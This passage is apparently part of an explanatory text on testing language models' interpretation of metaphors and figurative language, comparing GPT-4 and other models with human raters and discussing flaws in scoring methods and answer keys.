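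GPT-4 and 39 psychology students each wrote interpretations. The prompt called the sentences "expressions" and never mentioned metaphor, and GPT-4 had to keep to one short sentence so that its answers would not stand out by their length. Three student raters, who did not know that a model was involved, gave each interpretation 0, 1 or 2 points. To earn 2 points, an interpretation had to name a property of the source that described the target well. For the cemetery, GPT-4 wrote "a melancholic stage where the final acts of life are commemorated".

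GPT-4 had a higher average score than any of the 39 students. The statistical support is modest, because GPT-4 counts as a single participant and a difference this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. The students also took part for course credit, and a blank answer scored 0, so lack of effort may explain some of the gap. Even so, the result is strong evidence against simple word matching, because the model had no candidate answers to compare and had to connect two unrelated things in a way that blind raters found apt.

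GPT-4 and the students both scored higher on the 19 metaphors with a match online than on the others, and by similar amounts. These metaphors may therefore just have been easier or more familiar. A tester who looked only at GPT-4's scores could easily take the gap as a sign of memorisation, so anyone who splits a model's scores by exposure should split people's scores the same way.

Ichien and colleagues also reversed each metaphor. Given "A butterfly is a man", the students described a man as a butterfly about half the time. GPT-4 did the same for 56% of the reversed metaphors, and largely for the same ones (correlation 0.79). The researchers attribute this to a sense of what a cooperative speaker would mean. A simpler possibility is that both used the more usual pairing of subject and image.

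In a further study, GPT-4 interpreted eight short English poems, six of them unpublished and two published after its training data ended. A poet and editor who had not been told about the model rated seven of the interpretations excellent and one good. He also found them correct but without flair, and guessed that they might come from an AI program. He had written three of the poems and Holyoak another three, so the sample was hardly independent.

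The Serbian study lacks a control for the possibility that GPT-4 wrote its answer about the cemetery mainly from the associations of "theatre", such as stages and final acts. Pairing the same source with another target, as in "A parliament is a sad theatre", would test this. A good reading of the new sentence should mention performances that nobody believes in, and an answer about mourning would suggest that the model was not adapting the image to its subject.

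### Newer models and their free interpretations

Ye and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write interpretations of sentences from Fig-QA. Some interpretations of unusual comparisons were wrong. "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" means that the monks were not honorable, but one model wrote that they "had the privilege of legal representation". Other interpretations were right, such as "a very small appetite" for "the appetite of a chipmunk".

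To score the interpretations automatically, the researchers turned each one into a sentence vector. They measured its distance from the plane through the vectors for the correct reading, the reading of the other sentence in the pair, and a literal paraphrase written by a model. One student then rated a sample on a three-point scale. Interpretations close to the plane averaged 1.96 and distant ones 0.84, so the distance does help identify answers that miss the intended meaning.

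However, the distance cannot detect a reversed meaning. The other sentence's reading, which is usually the opposite of the correct one, also lies on the plane. A model that said the wet-tissue blanket "keeps me very warm" would have a distance of zero, the best possible score, so the average distances don't show how often newer models interpret these sentences correctly. To measure that, people would have to rate a random sample of the answers, as they did in the Serbian study.

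### Comparing human and model ratings

Even when a model gives the same answers as people, it may arrive at them differently. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in ratings of 240 sentences. The sentences covered idioms, sarcasm, jokes, emotion, Gen Z slang and plain literal statements. Half were altered versions that lacked the relevant feature, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". The researchers had 211 students and several models rate sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental a sentence was. Each student rated about 32 sentences.

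They compared the model's ratings with the human ratings in two ways. First, they averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated the model's averages with the human ones. Second, they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a list of numbers, computed the distance between every two sentences, and checked whether sentences that were far apart in the human ratings were also far apart in the model's. The table gives the overall correlations for the more tightly worded of two prompts.

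| Model | Average ratings | Distances between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from differently organised representations, particularly for idioms and slang. The lower figures in the last column are weak evidence for this, because averaging over many sentences removes noise. The first correlation would therefore tend to be higher even if a model and people organised the sentences in the same way.

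The researchers compared two groups of people, which can correct for the noise. But for the distances, they report human correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and 0.75 to 0.85 in another, although they had only one sample of people. With the second prompt, GPT-4's correlations for the separate types of sentence ranged from about 0.60 to 0.85, which is well below the higher human range but overlaps the lower one.

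The researchers also tested two newer Gemma models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and found no consistent benefit from size. On distances, the largest model did better than the 27-billion-parameter model on sarcasm (0.71 against 0.59) and slang (0.69 against 0.43). But agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the three models. The models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

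All of these measures come from ratings, not from activity inside the models. They also don't show whether a model knows what an idiom means. A model could rate "bite the bullet" as people do on most of the 40 questions and still explain it wrongly. It could also explain the idiom correctly but disagree with people about how sentimental it sounds.

### When a low score misleads

A model can also be better at interpretation than its score suggests. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons with machines need the same distinction. For example, babies who let go of their toys may know that objects fall but lack control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that floated without support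 than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. For language models, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that researchers use the distinction between performance and ability almost entirely to question good scores, not bad ones.

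The answer format alone can account for a gap between a model and people. Ichien and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the Fig-QA test set, with no examples, and it scored 91.3% against 94.4% for people. On 3.35% of the items it replied that neither reading was a direct interpretation, which the researchers counted as wrong. When it did choose a reading, it was right 94.4% of the time, the same as people. The items it declined may have been harder than average, so this doesn't prove that the two were equal, but a second prompt that required a choice would have settled the question.

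Demanding test formats lower small models' scores the most. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judgements of grammar, with easier and harder methods. The harder methods gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme case from research on false beliefs, in which a model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

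However, an easier format can let shortcuts back in. Comparing probabilities, for example, can favour familiar phrases. A tester who switches format to give a model a fairer chance should therefore rerun the shortcut-breaking items and the partial-input baselines in the new format. Literal questions in the same format can also help show whether the model's difficulty is with metaphor. If it can't choose between "steps" and "hierarchy" when Mark is painting a ceiling, its errors about his promotions may have another cause.

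Researchers can also infer too much from a particular kind of mistake. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri argue that metaphors left in a model's literal paraphrases, such as "sharp" for a mind, show that the model can't tell metaphorical from literal expressions, though they call for further research. But "sharp" is so conventional that a person asked for a literal paraphrase might well use it without noticing. Asking the model whether "sharp" is a metaphor in that sentence would test this ability better.

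Sometimes the answer key is open to dispute. In one question that Morosi and colleagues used, Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", nobody mows the lawn, and the model is asked whether Paul got the money. The expected answer is no, because people usually take such a promise to mean "only if". In strict logic, Paul might have earned the money some other way, so a model that answers "I can't tell" is reasoning correctly but gets no credit. The key suits a study of whether models draw the same inferences as people, but a low score is not evidence of faulty logic. Metaphor tests have the same problem whenever an expression has more than one sensible reading.

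A tester can look for disputed answers by having several people judge the model's errors without seeing the key. In the invented example, the model got 42 shortcut-breaking items wrong. If the judges preferred its answer on nine of them, its score would rise from 72% to 78%. Reviewing only the errors cannot lower a score, though, so the judges should also see a sample of the answers that the key counts as right.
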